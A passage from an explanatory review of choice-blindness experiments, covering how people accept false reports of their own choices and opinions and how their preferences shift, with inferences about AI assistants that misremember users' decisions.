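Pärnamets, by contrast, took the Lund experiment with 76 people as evidence that participants who said nothing about a swap were not just hiding what they had noticed. Participants' pupils were wider on swaps they detected than on swaps they did not report. When they detected a swap, they also answered faster, and looked less at the face and more at the possible answers.

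That comparison does not show whether pupils also responded to swaps people did not report. According to Grassi and colleagues, the Lund group found in a 2023 paper that pupils were wider on these swaps than on ordinary trials, but not as wide as on reported swaps. The Lund researchers attributed the wider pupils on unreported swaps to mental effort without awareness.

The two groups agree that people's pupils respond to swaps they don't report. They disagree about whether this response is weaker than the response to reported swaps, and the smaller experiments by Grassi and colleagues could easily have missed a difference. A weaker response would make sense if people noticed only some of the swaps they didn't report. That seems the most likely explanation, but people in the Lund experiment were not asked afterwards which swaps they had noticed, so its data cannot confirm this.

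People may sometimes be influenced by a false report even when they notice it. Some participants in the photograph experiment seem to have noticed the swap and then changed their minds, especially when they had found the choice difficult. One called the two pictures similar but thought the one on the screen "looks more vivid". Some people who don't correct a false report may still reject it. When participants in the pension experiment missed a swap, 62% of their explanations described the fund they had originally picked, and only 20% contained details that contradicted it.

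### Trust in whoever makes the report

People object more when they have reason to doubt the experimenter. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which the face a participant had chosen was swapped for another on the seventh, tenth and fourteenth of fifteen trials. In the first experiment, with 77 students, a fake Windows error interrupted the task after the eighth trial. An actor playing the experimenter then either fixed it confidently or admitted to lacking the skills. On the next swap, 44% of those with the incompetent experimenter objected, compared with 11% of those with the competent one and 13% of a group that saw no error.

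In the second experiment, an actor in the waiting room praised or criticised the laboratory to 41 students. A quarter of those who heard criticism objected to the first swap, and none of those who heard praise did. A third experiment, with 442 people online, varied only the welcome message and found a smaller difference in the same direction.

The effect did not last. By the final swap, the groups did not differ significantly in any of the experiments. The first two experiments were also small, and 44% of the group that met the incompetent experimenter is only 12 people. In the second and third experiments, the people with reason to doubt the experimenters were also slightly more likely to reject correct reports.

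Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a faint sense of error, which people report only if it is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how likely they think the experimenter is to have made a mistake. People seem to assume the experimenter is competent unless they see signs otherwise, since the group that saw no error behaved much like the group with the competent experimenter.

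None of these experiments involved an AI assistant, so applying their results to assistants is an inference. Suppose a decision had two possible outcomes, and the user's memory of it conflicts with the assistant's report. If their errors are independent, the chance that the assistant is right depends on how reliable each of them is. The reliabilities in this table are invented.

| | User's memory is right 80% of the time | User's memory is right 60% of the time |
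|---|---|---|
| Assistant is right 95% of the time | 83% | 93% |
| Assistant is right 70% of the time | 37% | 61% |

A user who defers to a reliable assistant is being reasonable and will usually be correct, but will also accept most of the assistant's rare mistakes. A more accurate assistant would make fewer misreports, but users would be more likely to believe each one. Improving accuracy would still help overall. For example, an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time and believed in 90% of those cases would produce 4.5 accepted misreports per hundred reports, while one that is wrong 30% of the time and believed in half of those cases would produce 15.

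Whether users notice a false report of their own choice depends on how reliable they think the assistant is. A user who has seen it make several mistakes may start checking what it says. But if this effect fades as quickly as it did in the laboratory, a single error won't keep a user alert for long.

### From the laboratory to an assistant

An assistant may misreport a decision months after the user made it, and the table above shows how the odds shift towards the assistant's account as the user's memory fades. Grassi and colleagues cite studies in which people were worse at detecting false reports that came days after the choice. Even people who remember an important decision may forget how close they came to deciding the other way, which is what the report "you were leaning towards going" describes.

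Users may still be able to reread the old conversation. Participants had nothing to check, and Wu deliberately kept the two responses from appearing side by side after the choice. But a record helps only someone who suspects an error and checks it, and a user who has just mentioned feeling restless at work wants to talk about that rather than check an old conversation.

Tests on language models hint at how much a record of earlier reasoning can help in noticing a false report. Wu told fifteen models that they had picked the response they had in fact rejected. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1.5% of these false reports when its earlier reasoning was in the conversation and 52% when it wasn't.

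The experiments give no reason to expect that users will contradict software more readily than a person, although doing so should be easier because there is nobody to offend. Wu's participants worked online, with no experimenter in the room, and objected less than participants in any other experiment. Those in the photograph experiment had an experimenter beside them throughout and objected to more than half of the swaps. However, the materials were so different that this comparison proves little.

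The form of the report probably matters more. A shopper who tastes the wrong jam from the right jar has physical evidence that this was the jam they chose, and would have to suspect a trick to doubt it. An assistant's statement about a past choice is much weaker evidence, so it should be easier to reject.

Other people can also help someone notice a false report. In another experiment that Pärnamets describes, pairs who chose a flatmate together from photographs caught 35% of swaps, while people choosing alone caught 20%. A partner who had talked over the job offer might remember how the evening ended, but could correct the assistant's reply only if they saw it.

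Users who notice an error may still let it pass, for example because they want to get on with the conversation. Wu argues that when people rate AI responses for training, a wrong label does the same damage whether the rater missed the swap or noticed it and said nothing. A user who silently disagrees with an assistant may keep their own view of the decision, but the wrong note stays in memory, and the assistant can repeat it months later, when the user remembers the decision less well.

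## What a false report does to later choices and opinions

Someone who doesn't correct a false report may still want what they wanted before. The user who turned down the job abroad could hear "you were leaning towards going", say nothing, and then turn down the recruiter as well. Researchers have to ask people again later to find out whether a false report changes what they want. They have done this with faces, asking a few minutes and about two weeks after a swap, and with opinions, asking a few minutes and a week after. People's answers usually moved towards the false report, but much of the shift faded within a week or two.

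### Choosing between the same faces again

*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) gives the full results of the experiment in which people chose between the same faces twice. Forty people, mostly students, chose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs. They explained six of their choices, and in three of those the experimenter used the card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. They rated the face in their hand from 1 to 10, then rated the other one. Next they chose a face from each of the 15 pairs again, without any swaps. Finally they rated every face on its own, in random order.

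| | Ordinary choices | Swapped choices |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the same face the second time | 93.3% | 56.6% |
| Lead of the originally chosen face, first rating | 1.49 points | −0.35 points |
| Lead of the originally chosen face, final rating | 1.2 points | 0.2 points |

These figures include swaps that people noticed. They noticed 11% at once and another 9% when they saw the original face again during the first rating. For a further 13%, they said only in the final interview that something had been odd. When they reported nothing at any stage, they repeated 43.8% of their choices, so they picked the face they had first rejected more than half the time. They repeated 82.5% of their choices when they did report a swap. This is still below the rate for ordinary choices, perhaps because some of these people did not realise the faces had been swapped until after they had chosen again.

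By the final rating, most of the effect came from people liking the rejected face more. They rated it 5.2 after a swap and 4.6 otherwise, while their ratings of the face they originally chose hardly differed. The same pattern appeared in Sharot's study of blind choices between holidays.

The effect is also much larger than the one in the blind-choice experiments. Johansson and colleagues compared trials in which people believed they had picked the face on the left with trials in which they believed they had picked the one on the right. The final ratings differed by a *d* of 0.73, nearly three times the average Izuma and Murayama found in their four studies. Because the swaps were random, Chen and Risen's objection does not apply. However, the statistical tests treat the 240 choices as independent, although they came from only 40 people, so the result is somewhat less certain than it looks.

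People might have come to like the rejected face just because they spent longer looking at it. Johansson and colleagues tested this with another 40 people. Half of them did the earlier experiment without the ratings, and repeated 83.3% of ordinary choices and 61.6% of swapped ones. For the other half, the experimenter openly handed over either the chosen or the rejected face to look at for ten seconds. These participants repeated 88.3% of their choices after looking at the chosen face and 78.3% after looking at the rejected one, a difference that could be due to chance.

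Johansson and colleagues conclude that longer viewing cannot be the mechanism, because 61.6% is significantly lower than 78.3%. Viewing probably is not the whole explanation, but the gap in the viewing group was almost half as large as in the swap group, and with 20 people in each, the experiment could not show whether viewing contributes. People in the viewing group also did not have to explain anything, so the extra shift in the swap group could come from thinking up reasons to like a face rather than from the false belief about having chosen it.

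Taya and colleagues raise a different problem with the first experiment. Participants always rated the face they had supposedly chosen before the other one. Someone who wanted to save effort could give the first face a higher score than the second, and that score might then influence later answers. The second experiment had no ratings, and swapping still lowered the share of repeated choices by about 22 percentage points, compared with 37 in the first. The ratings may have added to the effect in the first experiment, or the two groups may have differed by chance.

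### Faces two weeks later

In their own experiment in Singapore, Taya and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting the ratings in a separate task, about six minutes after the choices. Participants rated 40 faces one at a time, with no sign of which ones they had chosen. An average of 16 days later, 25 of the 32 participants rated the faces again online. The table shows how much higher these 25 people rated the chosen face than the rejected one, in standard deviations of each person's ratings.

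| | After about 6 minutes | After about 16 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chose, with no explanation | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained the choice, correct face on screen | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the choice, wrong face on screen | 0.38 | 0.55 |

At first, explaining why they had chosen a face they had actually rejected narrowed the chosen face's lead in participants' ratings, but it did not put the rejected face ahead. Participants rated the rejected face higher in 24% of swapped pairs and 15% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two weeks later, the swaps made no visible difference. With only 25 participants, the study could have missed a small remaining effect, but most of the original effect had clearly gone.

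Correct reports also had an effect. People who explained their choice while looking at the face they had chosen preferred that face more strongly than people who had chosen without explaining, and this effect also wore off. If the same happens with assistants, an accurate reminder of a decision would strengthen the user's preference for a while, and a misreport would do harm partly by replacing that reminder.

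### Political and religious opinions

People have little reason to think about strangers' faces after leaving a laboratory, but they do return to political questions, and thinking about them again could either preserve a shift in opinion or undo it. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues tested this at Lund University, first with 140 people and then with another 232 (*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, 2018).

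Participants used a tablet to respond to 12 statements about health care, education and the environment. One was that the state should take over responsibility for elementary schools from local authorities. For each statement, they marked their agreement on a line from "completely disagree" (0) to "completely agree" (100) and their certainty on a second line. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with them. The software had moved two of the four across the midpoint, to between 15 and 35 or between 65 and 85.

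Half the participants read out each statement and said where their answer was and what it meant. The other half also explained why they held that opinion. Anyone could change an answer by pressing a button, and the experimenter pointed this out to people who hesitated. A few minutes later, participants filled in a paper survey that repeated the four statements among others. About a week later, they came back and filled in another.

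Strandberg and colleagues measured how far each answer moved towards the opposite side. If someone first marked 25 and later marked 60, the shift was 35 points. Movement in the other direction counted as negative. The average shifts below are for all the reversed answers, including those participants corrected, compared with the answers the software left alone.

| | First experiment (140 people) | Second experiment (232 people) |
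|---|---|---|
| Reversed answers that participants accepted | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| Average shift after a few minutes | 12.8 points | 12.1 points |
| Average shift after a week | 4.6 points | 7.3 points |
| On the opposite side after a week: accepted | 41% | 47% |
| On the opposite side after a week: corrected | 10% | 8% |
| On the opposite side after a week: untouched | 12% | 17% |

The immediate shift was almost the same in both experiments, but about a third of it remained after a week in the first and three fifths in the second. If the estimates after a week are about as precise as the earlier ones, which have a standard error of 1.6 points, the true shift at that point could be from 1 to 8 points in the first experiment and from 4 to 10 in the second. Weighting the two experiments by number of participants gives an immediate shift of about 12 points that falls to about 6 after a week.

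A lasting shift of 6 points is not trivial, given that participants saw each false answer once and then went back to their normal lives for a week. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that the rest of the shift may have disappeared because participants' other opinions, friends or usual news sources moved their altered opinions back, or because participants forgot the false answer. The researchers expect that more of the shift would last if people were given further arguments for their supposed position. The experiments did not test this or the effect of repeating the same false report.

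Strandberg and colleagues say that opinions in their study had shifted by between 10 and 20 points after a week. They compare this with a 2016 study in which canvassers talked to people on their doorsteps for about ten minutes and shifted their attitudes to transgender people by about 10 points. But the range of 10 to 20 points excludes the half of the false answers that participants corrected.

Religious opinions also shift after false feedback. *I once was blind* (McKay, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which researchers reversed people's answers to questions such as whether there is life after death and whether religion is a force for good. Many participants defended the reversed answers, and their later attitudes moved in the same direction, a large effect (*d* above 1). Religious participants were no less likely than atheists to notice the reversals. The effect therefore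 does not seem to be limited to subjects that people rarely think about, although its size is not evidence of how long it lasts.

### Why corrected reports have to count

In the first political experiment, 41% of the accepted answers were on the opposite side a week later, compared with 12% of untouched answers. This difference of 29 percentage points is probably larger than the effect of accepting a false report, because people are more likely to accept false reports about opinions they hold weakly, and weakly held opinions are more likely to change anyway.

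Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of people's opinions are firm and half are weak. In an ordinary week, 4% of the firm opinions and 20% of the weak ones change sides, an average of 12%. Suppose also that false reports have no effect, and that people correct every false report about a firm opinion and accept every one about a weak opinion. Then 20% of the opinions with an accepted false report would change sides, compared with 12% of the opinions with no false report. The difference would arise only because people accepted false reports about the opinions that were already most likely to change, but a researcher might conclude that the reports changed people's minds. Chen and Risen found a similar mistake in the free-choice paradigm.

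If the researcher counted all the false reports, both accepted and corrected, 12% of the opinions would change sides, the same share as among the untouched ones. This average is the all-trials estimate. It is a fair comparison because the software selected answers to reverse at random, whereas the reversals people accepted were not a random selection. Medical researchers often count everyone they assigned to take a drug, including patients who stopped taking it, for the same reason.

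Participants in the political experiments tended to accept false reports about opinions they held less firmly. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average certainty in their original answers was 56 when they accepted the false version and 70 when they corrected it. In the second experiment, the figures were 58 and 77. It is less clear how much this inflates the results, since certainty did not significantly predict how far an opinion shifted. But in the second experiment, only 8% of corrected answers had switched sides after a week, compared with 17% of answers that had not been altered. This is consistent with people mostly correcting false reports about firm opinions, though restating an opinion may also have made it firmer.

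When accepted and corrected answers are counted together, about 26% of reversed answers were on the opposite side after a week in the first experiment and 27% in the second, compared with 12% and 17% of untouched answers. For every hundred false reports, then, about 14 more opinions were on the opposite side in the first experiment and 10 more in the second. The effect is real but much smaller than a reader would infer from the 41% and 47%.

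The all-trials estimate also doesn't depend on how researchers classify who noticed the error. Some people notice it but say nothing, as covert detection shows, and others change an answer without noticing the error. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, voters in Argentina changed about 7% of the answers that researchers had not altered, so some of the apparent corrections in these experiments may be ordinary changes of mind.

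The all-trials estimate covers both accepting the false report and shifting afterwards, so multiplying it by an acceptance rate would count acceptance twice. The shift of about 6 points comes from experiments in which people accepted half of the false answers. Because the estimate depends on how many people accept, the shift would probably be larger among users who accepted nearly everything an assistant told them about themselves, and smaller among users who checked.

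### Giving reasons

People who accepted a false answer shifted further if they explained it than if they only confirmed it. Strandberg and colleagues combined both political experiments and estimate that, among people who only confirmed their answers, accepted answers had shifted about 17 points more than corrected ones after a few minutes. Giving reasons added about 10 points, with a 95% interval from 3 to 16. After a week, accepted answers had shifted by about 10 points among people who only confirmed them and about 20 points among those who gave reasons. *The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020) concludes that confabulation plays an important part in changing people's attitudes.

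This comparison also leaves out the corrected answers. Across all reversed answers, corrected or not, giving reasons added only 3.0 points in the first experiment and 3.4 in the second, neither statistically significant (p = 0.23 and p = 0.085). This may be because people who had to give reasons corrected more of the false answers (53% versus 44% in the first experiment, 56% versus 46% in the second). These differences could also be due to chance. If they are real, trying to defend an opinion helps some people realise that they do not hold it. The false answers that people still accepted would then concern especially weak opinions, which might shift further for that reason alone.

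So giving reasons probably enlarges the shift. The results would fit two opposing effects, in which giving reasons helps more people catch the error but moves those who miss it further towards the false answer. The same would apply to a user whose assistant says "you were leaning towards going" and then asks what the attraction was. The question might remind the user that they had decided against going, but if it didn't, they would start listing the advantages.

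In the second experiment, participants spent between 36 seconds and a little over four minutes explaining an answer. Those who accepted a false answer did not shift significantly further if they talked about it for longer. Among those who ended up correcting the answer, every extra 39 seconds went with an additional shift of about 4 points. Strandberg and colleagues had the impression that these participants often began to defend the false answer before changing their minds, so even a reason someone abandons may affect their later opinion. But people who took longer to correct an answer may also have been less sure of their opinion in the first place.

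### Whether the shift spreads

The shifts described so far were in answers to the same question or ratings of the same face. For misreports to change a person's values, the shifts would have to spread to other opinions and choices, and the evidence that they do is weak.

The result that best supports the idea that the shift spreads comes from a study during a Swedish general election. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) asked people how they would vote and surveyed them on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. The researchers secretly changed the answers to fit the opposite coalition, discussed them with each participant, added up a total score and asked again about voting. Participants noticed no more than 22% of the altered answers, and their voting intentions moved towards the false score.

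*Depolarizing American voters* (Strandberg, Olson and colleagues, 2020) reports that the Argentine study did not find this effect on voting intentions. Among the political studies, this is the closest to a failed replication, but only the wider effect was missing. Voters in Argentina still accepted many false answers about particular issues, much as voters in Sweden did. Even in Sweden, participants had just seen a score that placed them with the other coalition, so the question about voting followed directly from the false report.

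Before the 2016 US election, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues also looked for a wider effect. They asked people in New York to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as experience and courage, by marking a line with one candidate at each end. For 69 of the 122 participants in the final sample, the experimenter covertly pasted a strip with more moderate answers over the originals. These participants corrected only 12% of the altered answers they had to explain. They were then told that most of their answers were "open-minded", and 94% gave reasons why that was so. One person who had strongly favoured Trump now claimed to support neither candidate.

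The participants then rated how competent each candidate was as a leader. The average gap between their ratings of the two candidates was 53 points, compared with 48 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. If the participants had really become more moderate, their gap should have been smaller than the control group's. They had accepted and explained a moderate position, but their overall judgement of the candidates had not changed.

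An online version with 498 people had a similar result but was a weaker test. Participants corrected 41% of the altered answers, and Clinton and Trump supporters did so equally often. At the end, everyone placed themselves on a line from Trump (0) to Clinton (100). The average was 64 for people who had received false feedback and 69 for the control group, a difference that was not significant. However, if both groups of supporters had moved toward the middle, their shifts would have partly cancelled out. Because there were three times as many Clinton supporters, the slightly lower average is consistent with a small moderating effect.

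Olson, Artenie and colleagues, in *Exploring the Mechanism of Choice Blindness*, tested whether the shift spreads to closely related answers. In a preregistered study, they gave 145 students a questionnaire about avoiding unpleasant experiences, a habit that can be harmful when the experience would have been useful. Some of the students then explained three answers that the researchers had secretly altered to suggest less avoidance. Most of them (80%) did not notice. A week later they reported less avoidance on those three questions, but not on the other questions from the same scale. Their life satisfaction and depression scores did not change either.

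If a shift does not spread to the other questions on the same questionnaire after a week, a single misreport about the job abroad seems unlikely to affect the user's decisions about savings or holidays. Repeated misreports about many different decisions might have a wider effect, but these experiments did not test that.

### Whether participants were only being consistent

Participants might have changed their later answers without changing what they wanted. Someone who has just told an experimenter why a face is attractive may pick it again to avoid looking foolish. Someone who noticed the swap may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly.

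Johansson and colleagues think it very unlikely that people notice the swap and keep quiet out of politeness. They say that people who don't report a swap talk about the face in the same way as people who received the one they chose, and don't score differently on tests of how much they want to please others. They also cite measurements in which pupils did not widen after unreported swaps, although *Restoring sight in choice blindness* has since found that they do. Their remaining argument is that preferences shifted less when people had noticed the swap. But politeness would produce the same result, because people who hid that they had noticed would be counted as not noticing, and the same politeness would lead them to choose the swapped-in face the second time.

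Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues argue that false feedback avoids the problem, because participants believe the false answer is their own and have no reason to play along. This assumes that everyone who accepted a false answer believed it, but some participants may have noticed the change without saying so (covert detection).

The design of the later questions is better evidence. Participants in Singapore rated 40 faces one by one, several minutes after their last choice. Their ratings shifted even though they would have found it hard to remember which faces they were supposed to like. In the political experiments, the old statements came back a week later among new ones, so anyone trying to be consistent had to remember what the tablet had shown. Some people probably could have, since there were only two false answers. The shift would fade whether people were forgetting the false answers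 or returning to their real opinions, so its fading doesn't settle the matter.

The American voters' ratings are evidence against politeness as an explanation. The voters had just described themselves to an experimenter as open-minded, which is flattering. Rating the two candidates closer together would have been an easy way to stay consistent, or to give the researchers what they seemed to want, but the voters didn't do so. Marchant and colleagues also found that people object more often when the experimenter seems incompetent, so those who accept a report are probably relying on it to some extent as evidence of what they chose.

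A third group of students in the experiment by Olson and colleagues explained answers that suggested less avoidance, but knew that the answers were hypothetical. A week later they too reported less avoidance, and the researchers found no large difference between them and the students they had deceived. Because the third group did not believe they had given those answers, a wish to stand by their own earlier answers cannot explain their shift. They may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Or they may have persuaded themselves by arguing for a position, in which case part of the effect of a false report does not depend on believing it. The experiment had 145 students in three groups, so it could have missed a moderate difference between the students who were deceived and those who knew the truth.

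Consistency and politeness probably account for some of the shift, especially when the same experimenter asks the same question a few minutes later, but they are less likely to explain all of it. For users of an assistant, it also matters whom they want to be consistent for. A user who only wants to avoid contradicting the assistant has no reason to treat the recruiter differently, because the recruiter knows nothing about the conversation. A user who wants to act like the person the assistant described might well take the recruiter's call more seriously, even without finding the job more attractive.

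## Why a believed choice turns into a preference

There are four main explanations for why people who accept a false report of their own choice later shift their preferences towards it. They differ on what happens when the user hears "you were leaning towards going", and so on what would strengthen or undo the effect.

The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in 1967 that people work out their attitudes partly by observing their own behaviour, much as they would with someone else's attitudes. Under this theory, called self-perception, a user who believes they leaned towards the job abroad would conclude that they like the idea. The effect should be strongest in people who have no clear view already, and absent when a choice reveals nothing about taste.

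Brehm was testing Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. It holds that people feel uncomfortable when their attitudes conflict with what they have done, and often change the attitude to remove the conflict. A user who wants to stay, but believes they earlier leaned towards going, could come to like the idea of going. This should happen only if the user senses a conflict.

The false report could also replace or blur the user's memory of the decision, leaving them nothing to check the assistant's version against. If so, the more the report damages that memory, the more the user's preferences should shift.

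Finally, users might persuade themselves. Someone who tries to explain why the job appealed to them will think of the salary or the climate, and may find these good reasons to go. This could happen even if they don't believe the assistant's report.

### Memory of the original choice

Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson (2015), in *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task*, asked 37 students to choose one face from each of 36 pairs. After eight of the choices, the computer showed them the face they had rejected as the one they had chosen. About fifteen minutes later, the students saw one face from each pair next to a similar new face, picked the one they recognised, and said whether they had originally chosen it.

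Students recognised the faces equally well with or without a swap, so they had looked at them. But swaps made the students worse at remembering which face they had chosen.

| | Correct about whether they had chosen the face |
|---|---|
| Ordinary choices | 78% |
| All swaps | 62% |
| Swaps they noticed | 73% |
| Swaps they accepted | 44% |

The fairest comparison is again between ordinary choices and all swaps. Students seem to have kept some memory of their original choice even when they accepted a swap. If the false report had replaced that memory, they would have been right about the original choice only about 22% of the time, which is how often they were wrong about ordinary choices.

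People may also be able to recover the original memory if they have a reason to look for it. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated how likeable 20 women looked, from 1 to 10, and then explained ten of their ratings. The researchers had changed three of these by three points, and participants noticed 41% of the changes. The researchers then revealed that they had altered some ratings, without saying which, and asked for the originals. Participants recalled the exact rating 46% of the time, whether or not it had been altered. They gave the false rating in only about 3% of cases, though their answers drifted slightly towards it.

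The warning probably explains much of the difference between these two experiments, because Pärnamets and colleagues didn't give one. But the tasks also differed, and some of the people in the rating experiment may have judged the faces again instead of remembering.

Eyewitness research has produced larger effects, which psychologists call memory blindness. Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues (2018), in *(Choice) Blind Justice*, describe an experiment they published in 2016. People watched a theft, picked the thief from six photographs, and later had to explain their choice while looking at a different photograph. More than half did not notice the swap. When everyone saw the six photographs again, 54% of those who had missed the swap changed their answer, compared with 13% of those who had noticed it. According to Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, 57% of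 the changes by people who had missed the swap were to the face they had been shown, well above the 20% expected from random picks among the other five. The remaining 43% were to faces nobody had suggested, so these people's memory of the thief was probably weak to begin with.

Stille and colleagues showed 54 people a film of a kidnapping and secretly altered three of each person's answers about it. When people accepted a false answer, they repeated it or moved towards it 68% of the time in a second questionnaire. They changed only 19% of their unaltered answers. Some people thought they had made a mistake and corrected a false answer, but their final answer was still closer to it than their original one. However, the second questionnaire followed immediately, so people may just have repeated what they had said. Stille and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which people accepted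 at most 6% of swapped identifications, and hardly anyone's choice changed a day later.

A false report can distort memory, but this can't fully explain why preferences change. Ratings also rose in the blind-choice experiments, where participants had no earlier decision to forget.

False reports may also change how people remember the options. *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory* (Cochran, 2015) describes a 2007 experiment by Henkel and Mather in which people chose between pairs of options, such as two cars with different good and bad features. A week later, the researchers reminded them of their choices, sometimes falsely. People then attributed more of the good features to whichever option they had supposedly chosen, including features that neither description had contained. This experiment is closer to how an assistant would misreport a choice than the face experiments are, because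 the false report was a reminder given days after the decision. After a false reminder, the user with the job offer might remember the salary and forget the long hours.

### Choices as evidence of taste

The blind-choice experiments mostly support self-perception, since ratings rose only when people took the supposed choice as a sign of what they preferred.

The experiment in which pairs chose a flatmate supports the same conclusion. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, reports that when pairs accepted a swap and explained the supposed choice together, their later joint choices shifted towards the person they had first rejected. But when the members chose separately, their individual preferences had not changed. If the arguments alone had persuaded them, each should have kept the new preference. Instead, they seem to have inferred what they liked as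 a pair.

Vogel also scanned people's brains while they explained their choices. Regions that people use to understand others were more active when participants explained a choice they had not made. Vogel takes this as tentative support for self-perception. But regions involved in checking memories and controlling thought were also more active, perhaps because the false report conflicted with what participants remembered.

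Two of Nakamura and Kawabata's results fit less well with the idea that people infer their preferences from their choices. People who supposedly picked the face they did not prefer should have concluded that they disliked it, but its rating did not fall. And when people learned that their choices could not have reflected their preferences, ratings of the chosen faces still rose, although someone who was only drawing an inference should have dropped it.

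Cochran tested whether a false report changes people's answers only when it is about themselves. After watching a slideshow of a theft, 165 students answered ten questions on 15-point scales, such as how tall the thief was. One group then reviewed what were supposedly their own answers, and the other reviewed what were supposedly another participant's. Cochran had moved three of these answers by four points. In both groups, students' later answers moved about one point towards the false ones. On one measure, the effect was larger when the answers supposedly came from someone else.

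The result shows that people can be misled about facts without believing that the false answer was theirs. This would be more surprising for preferences, because another witness can offer good evidence about a thief's height but little about whether a user wants to live abroad. The result is therefore weaker evidence against self-perception than it first seems. Students may also have been quicker to spot errors in answers presented as their own.

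### A false belief about egg salad

False beliefs about one's past can affect behaviour for months. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences* (Geraerts, Bernstein and colleagues, 2008), researchers told 120 students that egg salad had made them ill as children. They presented this as the result of a computer analysis of the students' questionnaires and asked them to elaborate on it. Another 60 students were controls. The researchers then offered everyone sandwiches, supposedly as a thank-you, and recorded what they chose. Four months later, 153 of the 180 students came to what they thought was an unrelated taste test.

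At first, students who had heard the false story ate fewer egg salad sandwiches than the control group, whether they believed it or not. Just thinking about the illness may have put them off. After four months, believers ate fewer than the control group (*d* = 0.66) and non-believers (*d* = 0.44). None of the students suspected that the taste test was about false memories, so they were probably not trying to please the researchers or look consistent.

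Only 41 students counted as believers, and they were not a random selection. People who already disliked egg salad may have found the story easier to believe. The belief also gave them an ordinary reason to avoid the food, whereas a user who hears "you were leaning towards going" learns nothing new about the job. Still, only three of the believers said they remembered being ill, so a false belief can apparently guide behaviour without a false memory. Dissonance doesn't explain the result well, because the students had no choice to justify.

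### Being told what kind of person one is

An assistant's notes may describe the user's character as well as their decisions. Research on targeted advertising suggests that such descriptions can also influence people. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) argues that an advertisement can act as a social label if people realise that it is based on their online behaviour.

In an article for The Conversation, the researchers report that people who saw an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product felt "greener", and people who saw one for a sophisticated restaurant felt more sophisticated, but only if they thought the advertiser had targeted them because of their online activity. In one study, they also became more interested in donating to an environmental charity. The implied label therefore affected more than their interest in the product, whereas false feedback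 about particular answers has rarely had wider effects. However, people who are interested in donating may not donate, and their interest may not last.

The labels worked only when they fitted people's past behaviour. Someone who had never shown interest in expensive restaurants did not start to feel sophisticated. If assistants' descriptions work the same way, partly true ones will have the most influence. For example, a user who spent an evening discussing a job abroad might well accept "you've always been drawn to living abroad", while someone who had never considered leaving home would dismiss it.

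### Discomfort and self-persuasion

Dissonance is the hardest of the four explanations to assess, because these experiments did not measure discomfort. People's pupils widen even after swaps they don't report, which might be a sign of conflict or of surprise. Sagana and colleagues suggest that people reduce dissonance by persuading themselves that they made the supposed choice, and that they can recall their original choice once warned of the deception. But their participants may have just searched their memories harder after the warning.

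Someone who notices a false report but defends it anyway has argued for something they don't believe. Festinger's dissonance theory predicts that people in this position will change their attitudes, which could explain why they might later prefer what the report described. Self-persuasion could also explain this change, without assuming that the person feels any discomfort. It also fits the students who explained answers they knew were hypothetical and still changed their own answers a week later.

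Giving reasons can change attitudes even when nobody has said anything false. *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?* (Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett, 2019) discusses a study of people who were dating. Those who listed reasons why the relationship was going well or badly then rated it differently from before. They may have mentioned whatever was easiest to put into words and based their new rating on that. In a related study, people who had given reasons were worse at predicting how their relationship would turn out, so their new attitudes may have had little influence on what they did.

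By contrast, people who explain a preference for a stranger's face often choose that face again. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett suggest that giving reasons strengthens a preference more when people have no existing view and little at stake. With a job abroad, as with a relationship, people usually have a view already and a lot at stake, so the reasons a user gives an assistant might change how they talk about the job more than how they respond to the recruiter.

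### Whether people are wrong about their choice or have changed it

Philosophers disagree about what happens when someone defends a face they rejected. On one view, which Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett call choice error, the person still prefers the original face and is wrong about their own choice. On the other, choice change, they have come to prefer the new face by the time they explain it. They are right about what they now prefer but don't realise their preference has changed. Dominic Lopes interprets the 2005 face experiment this way, arguing that people's belief about what they chose created the new preference.

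Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett think choice change is the better explanation in at least some cases, especially for moral and political opinions. They argue that we should believe people's sincere reports of their preferences unless we have good reason not to, and that having said something different earlier is not a good enough reason. They also point out that people's later choices often match the preference they defended, and that much other research has found that circumstances easily influence attitudes.

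The later choices are weaker evidence than they seem, because people made them after giving their explanations. Someone could start explaining a choice while still preferring the original option, then come to prefer the other one because of the reasons they gave. The investors who missed a swap but mostly described the fund they had originally picked may still have preferred that fund. And a person who says "I chose her because she had dark hair" is making a false claim about the past, even if they now prefer the dark-haired woman.

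So people may first be wrong about what they chose and then sometimes change what they want. Even people who reported nothing unusual in the repeated face experiment often went back to their original choice. A user who is only mistaken about the evening would turn the recruiter down again, but might not if their preference had also changed.

### What this means for an assistant

The four explanations make different predictions about what an assistant's misreport would do.

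| | A passing mention | Asking "why did you choose that?" | Showing the original words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-perception | Enough, if the user believes it | Adds little | Should undo the shift |
| Dissonance | Enough only if the user senses a conflict | Adds to it, because the user defends the choice | Removes the conflict, but attitudes may already have changed |
| Memory | Enough, especially after a long delay | Adds to it by rehearsing the false version | Corrects the record, and perhaps the preference |
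| Self-persuasion | Has little effect unless the user thinks of reasons | Causes most of the shift | Leaves the user's new reasons in place |

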